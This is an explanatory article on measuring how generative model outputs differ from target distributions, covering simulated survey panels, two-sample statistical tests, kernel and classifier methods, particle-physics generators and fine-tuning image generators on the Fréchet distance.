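A difference between model text and human text is a fault only when it departs from a stated target, and the makers of a chat assistant do not want it to write like the average person. Reinhart and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models used certain obscenities less than a hundredth as often as people did, which the developers presumably intended. Nieth and colleagues warn that the texts closest to the human distribution are not necessarily fluent, accurate or good stories.

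In the news comparison, GPT-4o produced very few quotations, although journalists use them often. But it had seen only a headline and three words, so any quotation it added would have been invented. Gude and colleagues suspect that training against false statements caused the shortage. Leaving out quotations is an error if the target is the *New York Times*, but correct if the target is a truthful paragraph based on a headline.

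In Reinhart's experiment, the prompt specified the same style, tone and diction, so a model that adds "tapestry" to a television script has failed at the task, even if the sentence reads well.

The target is even clearer in editing, because the user's own text shows the style to preserve. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) found that when people revised essays themselves, the share of each part of speech usually changed by less than 5%. Models asked for only minimal edits cut pronouns by 31% to 56% and increased adjectives by 40% to 87%, which moved the essays away from personal experience and towards impersonal argument.

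## Comparisons of simulated survey respondents with real ones

A survey records how often a population chose each answer, which gives researchers a numerical target. In silicon sampling, a researcher describes a person to a language model (for example, a married 45-year-old woman with a degree), has the model answer the survey as that person, and repeats this with hundreds of other descriptions. Companies and social scientists use the resulting panels to test questionnaires, estimate public opinion or predict how shoppers will react to an offer.

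Developers trained most of the models in these panels only to predict text and then to give answers that people prefer. Neither loss measures how closely a panel of simulated people matches a real one. Comparing a panel with a real survey therefore tests how well models trained on these two proxies reproduce a population's answers.

### Averages

In *Beyond Averages*, Moon, Kim and colleagues (2026) used an unpublished 2010 experiment, which is unlikely to be in any model's training data. In it, 52 Koreans in their twenties imagined shopping for instant noodles under 12 promotions, such as a coupon or a free gift from one of three brands. They said whether they would buy, which brand and how many packs. Ten models then answered the same questions, with each person's profile in the prompt.

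Moon and colleagues compared the number of packs chosen by simulated and real respondents, using both the averages and the whole distributions. They compared the distributions with the Wasserstein distance, which here is an average shift in the number of packs. They also scored two simple predictors built from the human data. One predicts the pooled distribution of all human answers for every promotion. The other predicts that everyone buys exactly the human average for the given promotion.

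| Source of answers | Error in average number of packs | Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled human answers | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| Everyone buys the human average | 0 | 2.67 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.73 | 1.81 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.43 | 1.47 |
| Eight other models | 1.67–2.95 | 1.67–3.16 |

Qwen3-VL-8B came closest to the human averages, but its distributions were nearly three times as far from people's as the pooled answers were. A correct average guarantees little about the distribution, because if everyone bought the average, the error in the first column would be zero but the distance would be larger than for eight of the ten models.

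The models were not especially good at matching averages either, because the pooled answers were more accurate than all of them. The promotions changed people's behaviour only modestly, so a predictor that ignored them lost little accuracy. The two columns are only roughly comparable. A Wasserstein distance can't be smaller than the gap between the means, but the reported distance is smaller for two models, so Moon and colleagues must have calculated or averaged the two measures differently.

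Results were much better for brand choice. The best model's estimates of the brands' shares were off by 5.5 percentage points on average, compared with 18 for the pooled answers, and its distributions were also closer to people's. But the prompt stated how each respondent had divided their preference among the three brands before seeing any promotion, so the model already had part of the answer.

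Even a close match on averages would not show that a model had simulated individual respondents. Doudkin (2026), in *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels*, compared simulated panels with asking models directly what percentage of the population would choose each option. The direct estimates were closer to the published figures in all nine pairings of a model with a set of questions. Their average error was 6.3 percentage points, compared with 12.4 for panels of up to 500 simulated people. The models may have memorized some of the published tables. For three demographic groups without a published table, neither method did better than using the national figures.

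### Spread

Lam, Voo and Ma (2026), in *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling*, simulated the 2,012 people in the Singapore part of the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs. They gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4 a description of each respondent based on 14 variables, including age, religion, ethnicity and job, and collected 30 sets of answers per respondent. On 27 questions about immigration and ethics, the simulated averages were off by about 0.4 human standard deviations. The simulated answers kept on average only 24% of the human standard deviation, or 23% when the model answered all the questions at once. Four of the ethics questions show how much this varied:

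| How justifiable is it? (1 = never, 10 = always) | Human mean | Simulated mean | Human standard deviation | Simulated standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft | 1.33 | 1.00 | 1.11 | 0.00 |
| Death penalty | 4.70 | 5.39 | 2.99 | 0.64 |
| Euthanasia | 4.06 | 4.34 | 3.17 | 1.18 |
| Homosexuality | 3.38 | 5.05 | 2.99 | 2.08 |

On eight questions, the model's answers did not vary at all. Seven of these were about acts such as theft, bribery and terrorism, which most people condemn but some real respondents did not rate as "never" justifiable. The model's answers about homosexuality varied the most relative to the human ones, with 70% of the human standard deviation. Lam and colleagues suggest that the model treated the subject as contested in Singapore. Its average answer was still 1.7 points too high, one of the largest errors among the ethics questions.

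Simulated answers can be expected to vary less than real ones when the model has only a few facts about each person, because people of the same age, religion and job disagree with one another. A model that gave every profile its correct average answer would keep the differences between profiles but lose those within them, much as training a weather model on squared error shrinks uncertain detail in its forecasts. If the facts in the prompt explained 6% of the variance in opinion, the model's answers would have √0.06, or about 24%, of the real standard deviation.

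More information about each person preserves more of the spread. In *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer*, Ku, Liu and colleagues (2026) had three open language models predict how respondents to a Taiwanese election survey answered 14 questions, given five demographic facts about each person and their answers to 28 other questions. The predictions kept 67% to 85% of the human standard deviation. A random forest, a standard statistical method, kept 72% after training on other respondents' answers, and a regression that used only demographics kept 38%. Methods that predict individuals from limited information can therefore lose spread whether or not they use a language model. The comparison somewhat favours the language models, because their prompts also included how the whole population had answered each question.

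Simulated answers can vary as much as real ones without matching what each respondent said. When asked to place respondents on an 11-point scale from independence to unification with China, two of the three models spread their answers more widely than people did. On average, the three models picked a respondent's exact answer 23% of the time, compared with 56% for the random forest.

When respondents may tick several options, simulated answers can vary so little that some options are never chosen. Doudkin counted 128 options across 11 pairings of a model with a set of questions, and no simulated person chose 66 of them. With two of five models, no simulated American had visited an emergency room, although 22% of real respondents had. Asking each simulated person for the probability of every option restored all the missing options. Those probabilities can give good estimates of each option's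 share, but they don't show which options one person would tick together.

### Combinations of answers

Suppose that half of a population answers yes to each of two questions. The answers can combine in very different ways:

| Answers to the two questions | Everyone gives the same answer to both | Answers are independent |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, yes | 50% | 25% |
| Yes, no | 0% | 25% |
| No, yes | 0% | 25% |
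| No, no | 50% | 25% |

The two populations have the same marginal distributions but different joint distributions, so every metric computed on one question at a time is identical for both. A campaign looking for people who support both of two proposals would find that they make up half of one population and a quarter of the other.

Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, introduce a measure of such differences, the respondent coverage gap. It treats a person's answers to 100 questions as a single point. The distance between two people is their average disagreement per question. For questions with unordered options, the disagreement is 0 if they chose the same option and 1 if they did not. For scales, it is the gap between their answers divided by the length of the scale. Kumagae and Kaneko find the nearest simulated person to each real one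 and calculate

coverage gap = (95th percentile of distances to the nearest simulated person) / (95th percentile of distances to the nearest other real person).

A value of 1 means the simulated panel covers the population as well as a second sample of real people would. At 1.25, the distance for the poorly covered people is 25% larger.

The measure works well only with many questions. In the two-question example, a panel with independent answers contains both combinations that real people give, so it would seem to cover them perfectly. If there were 100 questions, and half the population answered yes to all of them and half answered no to all of them, a panel generated the same way would do badly. Each simulated person would say yes about 50 times, and even the closest of 100 simulated people would disagree with a given real person on about 37 questions.

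Kumagae and Kaneko tested six language models on the American part of the World Values Survey and on the American National Election Studies, a survey of voters. They compared groups of 100 simulated people with groups of 100 real people who shared up to eight characteristics, such as sex and age.

They also built three baselines from the real answers. One draws each answer independently from the real distribution for that question. Another divides people into two types and draws independent answers within each type. The third, a Gaussian copula, draws a set of correlated bell-curve values for each simulated person and converts them into answers so that each question keeps its real distribution. It approximately reproduces the correlations between pairs of questions, but not more complicated patterns.

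| Source of respondents | Coverage gap, World Values Survey | Coverage gap, election survey |
|---|---|---|
| Second sample of real people | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gaussian copula | 1.04 | 1.09 |
| Two types of people | 1.11 | 1.14 |
| Independent answers | 1.16 | 1.25 |
| Six language models | 1.20–1.28 | 1.28–1.37 |
| Six language models after correction | 1.13–1.15 | 1.18–1.23 |

All six models did worse than the baseline of independent answers, which ignores every relationship between questions. This was partly because the models also failed to match the real answers to single questions, although the paper's title suggests otherwise. The last row shows the results after Kumagae and Kaneko adjusted the simulated answers to match the real distribution of answers to each question. The models then did better than independent answers but still worse than the other two baselines, so the remaining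 gap comes from how the answers combine.

Kumagae and Kaneko gave the baselines an advantage by fitting them to the real people in each group. When they fitted the baselines to different people from the same groups, the ranking hardly changed, although one model then tied with independent answers on the election survey.

The people simulated by Llama 3.3 70B resembled typical respondents but not less typical ones. On the election survey, Qwen3.5-9B instead produced combinations of answers unlike those of any real person in the sample.

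An earlier measure of correlation would not have detected these failures. It is based on how the average answers of different groups rise and fall together from question to question, so shuffling answers among the people within a group does not change it. On the World Values Survey, independent answers scored 0.994, almost the same as the 0.995 from comparing one half of the real sample with the other.

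Bang, Kim and Min (2026), in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, found that simulated Americans are more consistent in their politics than real ones. In tests of three models on up to three surveys, answers about unrelated issues were 1.6 to 4.6 times as correlated as real people's, and party identification explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variance. OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol differed most from real people, though it answered all of a person's questions at once, which may have made the answers more consistent. Lam and colleagues found the opposite error in Singapore, where simulated answers about immigration were less strongly associated with each other than real people's were.

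### Attempts to improve the panels

Kumagae and Kaneko tried several ways to reduce the coverage gap. Changing the sampling temperature from 0.1 to 1.5 moved it by at most 0.033. More reasoning before each answer and more expensive models usually helped a little. Showing the model all of a simulated person's earlier answers, instead of at most three, reduced the gap in every case. The largest improvement was from 1.27 to 1.16, on a set of groups where the copula scored 1.09. No setting did better than the copula with the same number of simulated people.

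Larger panels also helped, because more simulated people leave fewer empty regions. With 10,000 simulated people for every 100 real ones, the gap on the World Values Survey was still between 1.09 and 1.13 for the three models tested at that size. Extending the trend suggests that these models would need at least 500,000 simulated people per group to reach 1.

Bang and colleagues point out that a higher temperature, an instruction to avoid stereotypes or an added life story weakens the excess correlations, but does so by making each simulated person's answers less stable. When real people answered the same questions again ten days later, they mostly gave the same answers. For one model with these remedies, the correlation between two rounds of simulated answers was only 33% to 59% of the human level. Surveying the same simulated people twice would therefore produce far too many changed answers.

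Bang and colleagues instead gave each simulated person lasting traits: a level of political interest, a set of values and, for less engaged people, departures from their party's line on particular issues. They then adjusted the answers to match published totals for each party. When they compared methods at the same level of consistency, theirs had the lowest correlation error in all six combinations of model and survey. It did not reach human accuracy; with one model and survey, its error was 1.68, compared with 1.10 between two samples of real people.

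### The best results, and when averages are enough

The most accurate simulations of individuals use much richer information than a demographic profile. Ku and colleagues cite work by Park and colleagues, who gave models transcripts of two-hour interviews and had them predict the same people's answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey. The models were 85% as accurate as people were at reproducing their own answers later. For example, if people repeated 80% of their answers, the models predicted 68% correctly. As Kumagae and Kaneko note, Park and colleagues acknowledge that such models can predict individuals well and still misrepresent how attitudes correlate across the sample.

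Fine-tuning on survey answers changes the proxy, because the model now trains on data from the kind of population the panel should reproduce. Bang and colleagues cite evidence that fine-tuning improves accuracy, but also a 2026 study in which fine-tuned models still failed to reproduce the correlations in the World Values Survey. Kumagae and Kaneko did not test fine-tuned models, so their results do not show whether fine-tuning would reduce the coverage gap.

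Simulated respondents have also predicted the results of experiments well. Ku and colleagues report that across 70 experiments, the effects Hewitt and colleagues simulated with GPT-4 had an adjusted correlation of 0.91 with the real effects. An experimental effect is a difference between two averages, so an error that shifts both groups equally cancels out.

Matching averages is enough for questions that depend only on averages, such as which of two messages is more persuasive or roughly what share of people support a policy. The averages still need checking against real data for the population being studied, and Doudkin's results suggest that asking the model for the shares directly may work better than simulating a panel.

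Other uses depend on the spread of answers or on how each person's answers combine. The number of people a survey needs grows with the variance of their answers, so a researcher who based the sample size on a simulated panel with 24% of the real standard deviation would recruit about one-seventeenth of the people needed. A company that wants to know how many customers like both a product and its price needs the joint distribution, which it can't get from separate averages.

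## Statistical tests for hidden differences

A two-sample test estimates how often chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed between two sets of outputs. It measures that difference with a statistic, a number that tends to grow as the two distributions become less alike. The choice of statistic determines which differences the test can detect.

### Shuffling the labels

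Suppose four sentences by journalists have 12, 15, 18 and 21 words, and four sentences by a model have 24, 26, 29 and 31. The test statistic is the difference between the average lengths, 16.5 and 27.5, which is 11. If both sets came from one distribution, every way of labeling four of the sentences "journalist" and four "model" would be equally likely. There are 70 such labelings, and only the actual one and its exact reverse give a difference of 11. The p-value, the probability of getting a difference this large by chance, is therefore 2 in 70, or 2.9%.

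Larger samples have too many possible divisions to list, so software shuffles the labels at random and counts how often the shuffled gap is at least as large as the real one. An example in *Bellman Contraction under MMD* (2026) uses 70 samples from each distribution and 2,000 shuffles. Researchers usually declare a difference when the p-value is at most 5%, a threshold called the level of the test. If the distributions are identical, this rule gives a false alarm at most 5% of the time, at any sample size. Diefenbacher and colleagues point out that shuffling also works with any statistic and requires no assumptions about the shape of the distributions.

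A permutation test has to shuffle labels in a way that fits how the researchers collected the data. Sentences from one article resemble each other, so the test should move whole articles between the groups. If people and a model answered the same prompts, it should swap labels only within each prompt.

*Refereeing the Referees* (2024) describes an alternative for targets that can supply unlimited samples, such as physics simulators. Researchers calculate the statistic for many pairs in which both samples come from the target, to see how much the statistic varies by chance.

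A high p-value does not show that two distributions match, because the samples may be too small to reveal the difference. Equivalence tests instead assume that the difference exceeds some tolerance until the data show otherwise. *Kernel Tests of Equivalence* (2026) develops such tests for the kernel distance described below.

### How many outputs a count needs

The power of a test is the probability that it detects a real difference of a given size. Researchers often aim for 80%. If a word appears in a share *p* of the target's outputs and a share *q* of the model's, the number of outputs needed from each source is approximately

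*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*)] / (*p* − *q*)².

At the 5% level, the threshold for declaring a difference is 1.96 standard errors, because chance alone produces a larger gap 5% of the time. If the true gap is 0.84 standard errors above that threshold, the measured gap will exceed the threshold 80% of the time, which gives the test 80% power.

| Rate in the target | Rate in the model's outputs | Outputs needed from each source | Outputs needed when testing 1,000 words |
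|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 55% | 1,600 | 4,800 |
| 10% | 20% | 200 | 600 |
| 1% | 2% | 2,300 | 7,100 |
| 0.01% | 0.0275% | 96,000 | 294,000 |

The last row applies the 175% rise in "goblin" to an assumed starting rate of 1 in 10,000. At that rate, the word would appear about 10 times in 96,000 answers from before the change and about 26 times in 96,000 from after it. Someone who read 1,000 of the later answers would have a 76% chance of never seeing the word. If the starting rate were 1 in 1,000, about 9,600 answers from each period would be enough to detect the rise.

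### Testing many words at once

Developers rarely know in advance which word to count. If they test 1,000 words at the 5% level, they can expect about 50 false alarms even when the model matches the target perfectly.

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 1,000 words, a word counts as different only if its p-value is at most 0.00005, which keeps the chance of any false alarm to at most 5%. This stricter threshold replaces 1.96 in the formula with 4.06, which roughly triples the number of outputs needed (last column of the table). It also requires more shuffles. The real labelling counts as one of the possible arrangements, so 2,000 shuffles cannot give a p-value below 1 in 2,001. Reaching 0.00005 takes about 20,000 shuffles.

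If developers only want a list of suspicious words to investigate, they can use the less strict Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. It selects the longest list of *k* words whose p-values are all at most 0.05 × *k*/1,000. For example, a list of 20 words qualifies if every p-value is at most 0.001. Among 1,000 words with no real difference, about one would have a p-value that low by chance, so about one of the 20 words is likely to be a false alarm.

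Developers can also use one batch of outputs to pick out suspected differences, then test only those on a fresh batch. If they narrow 1,000 possible differences to ten, the correction for multiple testing divides the significance level by 10 instead of 1,000.

### Kernel distances

Counting words one at a time misses errors in how they combine. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares whole outputs using a kernel, a function that measures how similar two outputs are. Its square is

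MMD² = average similarity of two target outputs + average similarity of two model outputs − 2 × average similarity of a target output and a model output.

If the distributions are identical, all three averages are equal and the result is zero. *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests* (2026) gives the equivalent definition behind the name, in which the MMD is the largest gap between a function's averages under the two distributions, taken over a certain set of functions.

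The simplest kernel is 1 when two outputs are identical and 0 otherwise. With this kernel, MMD² is the sum of the squared differences between each output's frequencies in the two distributions. *AgentProv* (2026) uses it to compare how AI agents choose among tools. The kernel also detects the error in the "New York" and "Los Angeles" example, where a faulty model produces all four combinations of first and second word equally often. Two randomly drawn outputs match half the time if both come from the target, and a quarter of the time if one or both come from the model, so MMD² is 0.5 + 0.25 − 2 × 0.25 = 0.25.

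This kernel is useless for long texts, because almost no two are identical. *Model Equality Testing* (2024), which tests whether an online service is running the language model it advertises, instead uses a kernel that counts the positions at which two texts have the same token. Its tests could detect common changes to a model, such as fine-tuning, watermarking and storing the parameters at lower precision. But MMD² with this token-matching kernel depends only on how often each token occurs at each position. The model that produces "New Angeles" uses each word with the correct frequency in each position, so its MMD² from the target is exactly zero.

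For numbers, a common choice is the Gaussian kernel, exp(−(*x* − *y*)²/2*ℓ*²), where the width *ℓ* determines how close two values must be to count as similar. In the two-temperature example, suppose a model draws its forecasts from a bell curve with the target's mean and standard deviation, 15 and 5 degrees, instead of forecasting 10 or 20. Comparing means and variances will never reveal this error. The Gaussian MMD is above zero at any width, but the width strongly affects how many forecasts a test needs to detect the difference. At a width of 1 degree, 20 forecasts from each source are nearly always enough. At 50 degrees, MMD² is less than 0.00000001, and a test would need roughly ten million. *Limits of quantum generative models with classical sampling hardness* (2025) describes the same problem for models whose MMD from the target shrinks exponentially as they grow, so no practical number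 of samples is likely to reveal a difference.

Kernels can be compared fairly by the power of their tests, but not by their MMD values, because multiplying a kernel by a constant changes its MMD without changing what it can detect. *Two-Sample Testing via Generative Processes* (English, Fukumizu and Suzuki, 2026) measured the power of several tests at the 5% level on an artificial benchmark in which both samples form a grid of clusters and only the clusters' shapes differ.

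| Test | Power with 90 samples from each source | 180 | 270 | 360 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian kernel, standard width | 5% | 5% | 7% | 6% |
| Gaussian kernel, width chosen on half the data | 10% | 20% | 39% | 56% |
| Classifier trained on half the data | 6% | 18% | 34% | 56% |
| Kernels of many widths combined | 12% | 41% | 77% | 94% |
| Test by English and colleagues | 14% | 53% | 93% | 99.9% |

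The standard width is the median distance between samples. On this benchmark, that distance spans several clusters, which blurs the shape of each one. With that width, the test detects real differences only slightly more often than it raises false alarms. The new test mixes pairs of samples, one from each source, in unequal proportions, adds noise, and checks whether swapping the proportions changes the result.

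Choosing the width on half of the data leaves only the other half for the test. When English and colleagues used extra samples to choose the width and kept all 360 for testing, power rose from 56% to 96%. Computing time also matters, because an ordinary MMD test compares every pair of samples. *A Martingale Kernel Two-Sample Test* (2025) proposes a faster test and reports slightly lower power.

### Classifiers

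Another approach is to train a classifier to tell target outputs from model outputs and then check whether it does better than guessing on outputs it has not seen. With equal numbers from each source, an ideal classifier would give output *x* the score *C* = *p*(*x*)/[*p*(*x*) + *q*(*x*)], where *p* and *q* are its probabilities under the target and the model. Rearranging gives

*w*(*x*) = *C*/(1 − *C*) = *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*).

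This weight is the likelihood ratio. A weight of 2 means that the model produces an output half as often as it should, and a weight of 0.5 means twice as often.

The Neyman–Pearson lemma states that no test has higher power than a likelihood-ratio test with the same false-alarm rate. Suppose we test whether an output *x* came from the target, which produces it with probability *p*(*x*), or from the model, which produces it with probability *q*(*x*). Each output that the test accepts as evidence for the target adds *p*(*x*) to the power and *q*(*x*) to the false-alarm rate. The most powerful test with a false-alarm rate of 5% therefore accepts the outputs with the highest ratio *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*) first, until the rate reaches 5%. For several independent outputs, the test uses the product of their ratios.

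The lemma assumes that both distributions are known. A classifier has to estimate the ratio from limited data, and the outputs used to train it can't also be used for the test. On the cluster benchmark, the classifier was no more powerful than a single kernel whose width was also chosen using half the data. The gap was smaller for images of handwritten digits. In one of five comparisons, a classifier test had a power of 26% and the combined kernels 25%. *A universal vision transformer for fast calorimeter simulations* (2026) reports that one kind of classifier was less sensitive to errors in simulated particle showers than another kind given the same information.

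Researchers often summarise a classifier's performance with the AUC, the probability that the classifier scores a random target output higher than a random model output. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Diefenbacher and colleagues warn that an AUC near 0.5 can mean either that the generator is accurate or that the classifier failed to learn the difference. To check the classifier, they suggest weighting each generated output by *w* and comparing the resulting histograms with the target's. A visible mismatch shows that the classifier is unreliable, but matching histograms do not prove it correct, because errors may remain in combinations of quantities.

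### Locating errors in particle simulations

Particle physicists use generative models to replace slow simulations of collisions and detectors. In *How to understand limitations of generative networks*, Das, Favaro and colleagues (2024) used classifier weights to find where such models go wrong.

Researchers deliberately introduced an error into a set of simulated jets, which are narrow sprays of particles, by removing every jet above a certain mass. They then trained classifiers to distinguish the altered set from the original, using 100,000 jets from each, and combined 25 versions because individual results varied. The AUC was 0.495, which on its own would suggest that the two sets were identical. But the weights calculated from the classifiers' outputs had a long tail above 1 that contained only original jets, and selecting jets from that tail revealed that the heavy ones were missing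 from the altered set.

The AUC could not have been much higher. If the removed jets made up 1% of the total, even an ideal classifier could recognise only that 1% and would have to guess on the rest, which gives an AUC of 0.505.

Das and colleagues then applied the method to real generators:

| Generated data | AUC | Main errors located by the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Photon showers in a detector | 0.543 | Too few showers that develop late; too few sparse, low-energy showers |
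| Pion showers in a detector | 0.648 | Errors almost everywhere, including too many showers with no energy in the deeper layers |
| Z boson with two jets, older generator | 0.635 | Peak in the Z boson's mass too wide |
| Z boson with three jets, newer generator | 0.590 | Wrong distribution of angles between jets |

For the older Z boson generator, the weights reached about 1.5 at the centre of the mass peak and fell to between 0.6 and 0.8 on either side, as expected when a model smears out a peak. The newer generator reproduced the mass peak accurately, but at least 95% of its events with weights below 0.06 contained two jets closer together than the real data allow. The weights also revealed an error in the mass of the third jet, which a list of standard summary statistics would have missed because physicists do not usually check that mass for this kind of generator.

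The weights show where an error lies but not what caused it. Das and colleagues suspect that noise added during training caused some of the errors in the photon showers, and that too little training data caused those in the third jet.

Two newer studies also use classifiers to supplement simple comparisons. *Just CaloCHILL* (2026) compares showers on one quantity at a time, then trains a classifier on eight quantities to check their combinations. It deliberately leaves out the number of hits because the generators probably use very similar models for it, so the test is insensitive to errors in that number. *Shower Shapes and Data-Driven Simulation Studies using a Highly Granular Crystal ECAL* (2026) measures how much each part of a detector contributes to its classifier's decisions. The energy in the first two layers and in the centre contributed most, so the developers know where to improve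 the generator.

### When a simple count is the better test

Testing a single count or average is more powerful than a general test when the error directly affects that count or average. Suppose one word out of 1,000 has risen from 1% to 2% of outputs, and the words occur independently. Testing that word alone requires about 2,300 outputs from each source. A general test might add up the squared differences for all 1,000 words, each scaled by its expected chance variation. This requires about 34,000 outputs from each source, because chance differences in the other 999 words obscure the real one.

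Knowing the reference value exactly also reduces the number of outputs needed. If the correct rate is known to be 1%, about 980 outputs from the model are enough, compared with a total of 4,600 when both rates are estimates. Conservation laws in physics provide exact reference values. Diefenbacher and colleagues note that a generator can match the data statistically on average and still violate such a law.

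The statistic also must not have been used to train or choose the model. Otherwise, the outputs may match the target on that statistic without being closer to it in other ways.

A simple statistic can't detect an error that leaves it unchanged. The mean and variance, for example, don't distinguish the bell curve of temperatures from the target. The FID has the same weakness because it uses only the means and covariances of network features, so it is zero for any two distributions that share them. Counting forecasts between 12 and 18 degrees would reveal the bell curve's error, since 45% of its forecasts fall in that range and none of the target's do, but the tester would have to think of checking that range.

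### What samples alone can estimate

GANs and many online services produce outputs without revealing how probable each one was, so nobody can calculate their log-loss directly. *Proper Losses for Discrete Generative Models* (Frongillo, Kimpara and Waggoner, 2022) identifies which losses can still be estimated from samples.

Replacing the unknown probabilities with observed frequencies can favour the wrong model. Suppose the target is a coin that lands heads 10% of the time, and the loss is the squared difference between that rate and the share of heads in ten tosses of a model's coin. The expected loss is the squared error in the model's rate plus the variance of the observed share. A coin that lands heads less often has a smaller variance, so a coin that lands heads about 5.6% of the time has the lowest expected loss. Selecting models by this loss would therefore make rare outputs even rarer.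 Subtracting an estimate of the variance removes the bias.

With a fixed number of samples, an estimate that is correct on average exists only if the loss is a polynomial in the probabilities, meaning a sum of terms that multiply probabilities together. The highest number of a distribution's probabilities in any term is the number of samples needed from that distribution. The squared distance between two distributions, for example, needs two outputs from each. The estimate is

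One way to test whether a model's outputs differ systematically from the target is to draw two independent outputs from each and count exact matches. A mixed pair contains one model output and one target output, so there are four mixed pairs. The statistic is: (1 if the two model outputs match) + (1 if the two target outputs match) − ½ × (number of matches among the four mixed pairs). Its expected value is zero if the model and target have the same distribution, and positive otherwise. A single draw is noisy, so the test averages the statistic over many draws.

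This is the MMD² formula with a kernel that checks whether two outputs are identical. It is correct on average no matter how many outputs are possible, but a single estimate from four outputs is extremely noisy. A related loss, the Brier score, needs two outputs from the model but only one from the target, which suits weather forecasting, where each day has only one outcome.

Cross-entropy does not qualify, because a logarithm is not a polynomial. In a fixed number of samples, an output with a probability of one in a billion will usually look the same as one with a probability of zero, but the first has a log-loss of about 21 nats and the second has an infinite one.

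Frongillo and colleagues found a way around this by making the number of samples random. The logarithm can be written as an endless sum:

−ln *p* = (1 − *p*) + (1 − *p*)²/2 + (1 − *p*)³/3 + …

A sample of ten allows unbiased estimates of powers only up to the tenth. If the sample size follows a Poisson distribution, which has no upper limit, every term has an unbiased estimate, and so does the cross-entropy. Frongillo and colleagues leave the variance of this estimate to future work, so the result does not show that the method is practical.

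### Outputs that pass every efficient test

A test that can in principle detect any difference may still need more computing time than anyone has. Cryptographers rely on this when they use pseudorandom generators. These generators turn a short string of random bits, the seed, into a much longer string, which cryptographers believe no efficient program can distinguish from truly random bits.

In *Minimax Optimality (Probably) Doesn't Imply Distribution Learning for GANs*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2022) tested a generator that turns a seed of 50 random bits into a 200-bit string. Each output bit depends on only five bits of the seed. The generator can produce at most 2⁵⁰ different strings (about 10¹⁵), while the target includes all 2²⁰⁰ (about 10⁶⁰). They trained four networks, with one to four hidden layers, to distinguish the generator's outputs from random strings, and none did better than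 guessing.

The birthday test would find a repeated string within about 40 million outputs with a seed that short, but it could need more than 10¹⁵ outputs with a 100-bit seed.

Chen, Li and colleagues also prove that, for a wide range of targets, a small network can generate outputs whose distribution is far from the target in Wasserstein distance, even though no discriminator of practical size can detect the difference. The proof assumes that pseudorandom generators of this simple kind exist, which most cryptographers believe but nobody has proved. A generator that passes every feasible test may therefore still produce outputs with very little variety.

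Some researchers think ordinary training is unlikely to produce a generator whose outputs differ from the target in ways no efficient program can detect. They also point out that outputs with only undetectable differences should be good enough for people and for any software that uses them.

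## Experiments that train a model on the metric itself

When developers fine-tune a model on the metric that exposed a systematic difference, the metric becomes a proxy loss. Image researchers have tested the effects of this with the FID, which for years was used only to evaluate image generators. Others have trained models to match a few chosen statistics, such as the share of each animal in generated pictures.

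### What the Fréchet distance compares

The Fréchet distance treats each of two sets of outputs as a bell curve and measures how far apart the two curves are. If each output is a single number, and the sets have means *μ*₁ and *μ*₂ and standard deviations *σ*₁ and *σ*₂,

distance = (*μ*₁ − *μ*₂)² + (*σ*₁ − *σ*₂)².

In the two-temperature example, the Fréchet distance from the target is 0 for faithful sampling, 25 for a constant forecast of 15 degrees, and 50 for a constant forecast of 20 degrees. Unlike squared error, the Fréchet distance therefore ranks the right distribution first.

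If each output is a list of numbers, the formula becomes

distance = |*μ*₁ − *μ*₂|² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2√(Σ₁Σ₂)).

Here Σ₁ and Σ₂ are covariance matrices, which record the variance of each number and how each pair of numbers varies together. The square root is a matrix square root, and Tr adds up the entries on the diagonal. To compute the FID, software passes each picture through Inception, an image classifier, and applies the formula to 2,048 numbers from one of the network's last layers.

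As with the bell curve of temperatures, two very different distributions can have a distance of zero. A variable that is always −1 or +1, with equal probability, has the same mean and standard deviation as a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. But about 38% of the bell curve's values lie within 0.5 of zero, where the other variable has none. Training on this loss would therefore not correct a model that produced the bell curve when the target was −1 or +1.

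### Turning the FID into a loss

In *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation*, Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026) trained image generators on the Fréchet distance. The main obstacle is sample size, because a reliable estimate of the covariances requires tens of thousands of images, but a training step can usually handle only about a thousand.

The researchers solve this by keeping running averages of the features and of the products of pairs of features, which together give the mean and covariance. At each step, the generator makes 1,024 pictures, and each running average becomes 0.999 times its old value plus 0.001 times the new batch's average. The software calculates the Fréchet distance from these averages, but when it adjusts the generator, it accounts only for how the generator affects the current batch. For the real photographs, it needs only the mean and covariance of the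 features, which the researchers calculate once in advance.

Researchers fine-tuned generators already trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. A small generator's FID fell from 3.31 to 0.81. When they estimated the distance from each batch alone, the generator's FID rose to 3.84 instead. The largest generators reached 0.72. ImageNet's validation photographs, real pictures kept out of the training set, score 1.68. By this measure, the generated pictures are closer to the training photographs than other real photographs are.

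In a blind comparison, however, people preferred real photographs to the best generator, whose FID was 0.77. The 17 participants cast 2,929 votes on sets of nine pictures. They did prefer the fine-tuned generators to the originals, so the fine-tuning had improved the pictures. The pictures had also become more varied, with recall in the best generator rising from 0.59 to 0.68, close to the 0.66 of the validation photographs.

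### Six networks instead of one

The Fréchet distance works with features from any network. Yang and colleagues therefore devised a broader metric, which starts with a ratio for each network:

ratio = (distance of generated pictures from training photographs) / (distance of validation photographs from training photographs).

The score is the average of this ratio over six networks that learned from pictures in different ways. Real validation photographs score 1 by definition. The table shows the small generator after fine-tuning on features from different networks.

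| Networks used for fine-tuning | FID | Average ratio over six networks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.31 | 13.70 |
| Inception | 0.81 | 10.81 |
| DINOv2 | 4.89 | 8.47 |
| MAE | 6.42 | 6.63 |
| SigLIP2 | 7.71 | 5.85 |
| SigLIP2, Inception and MAE | 0.94 | 4.20 |

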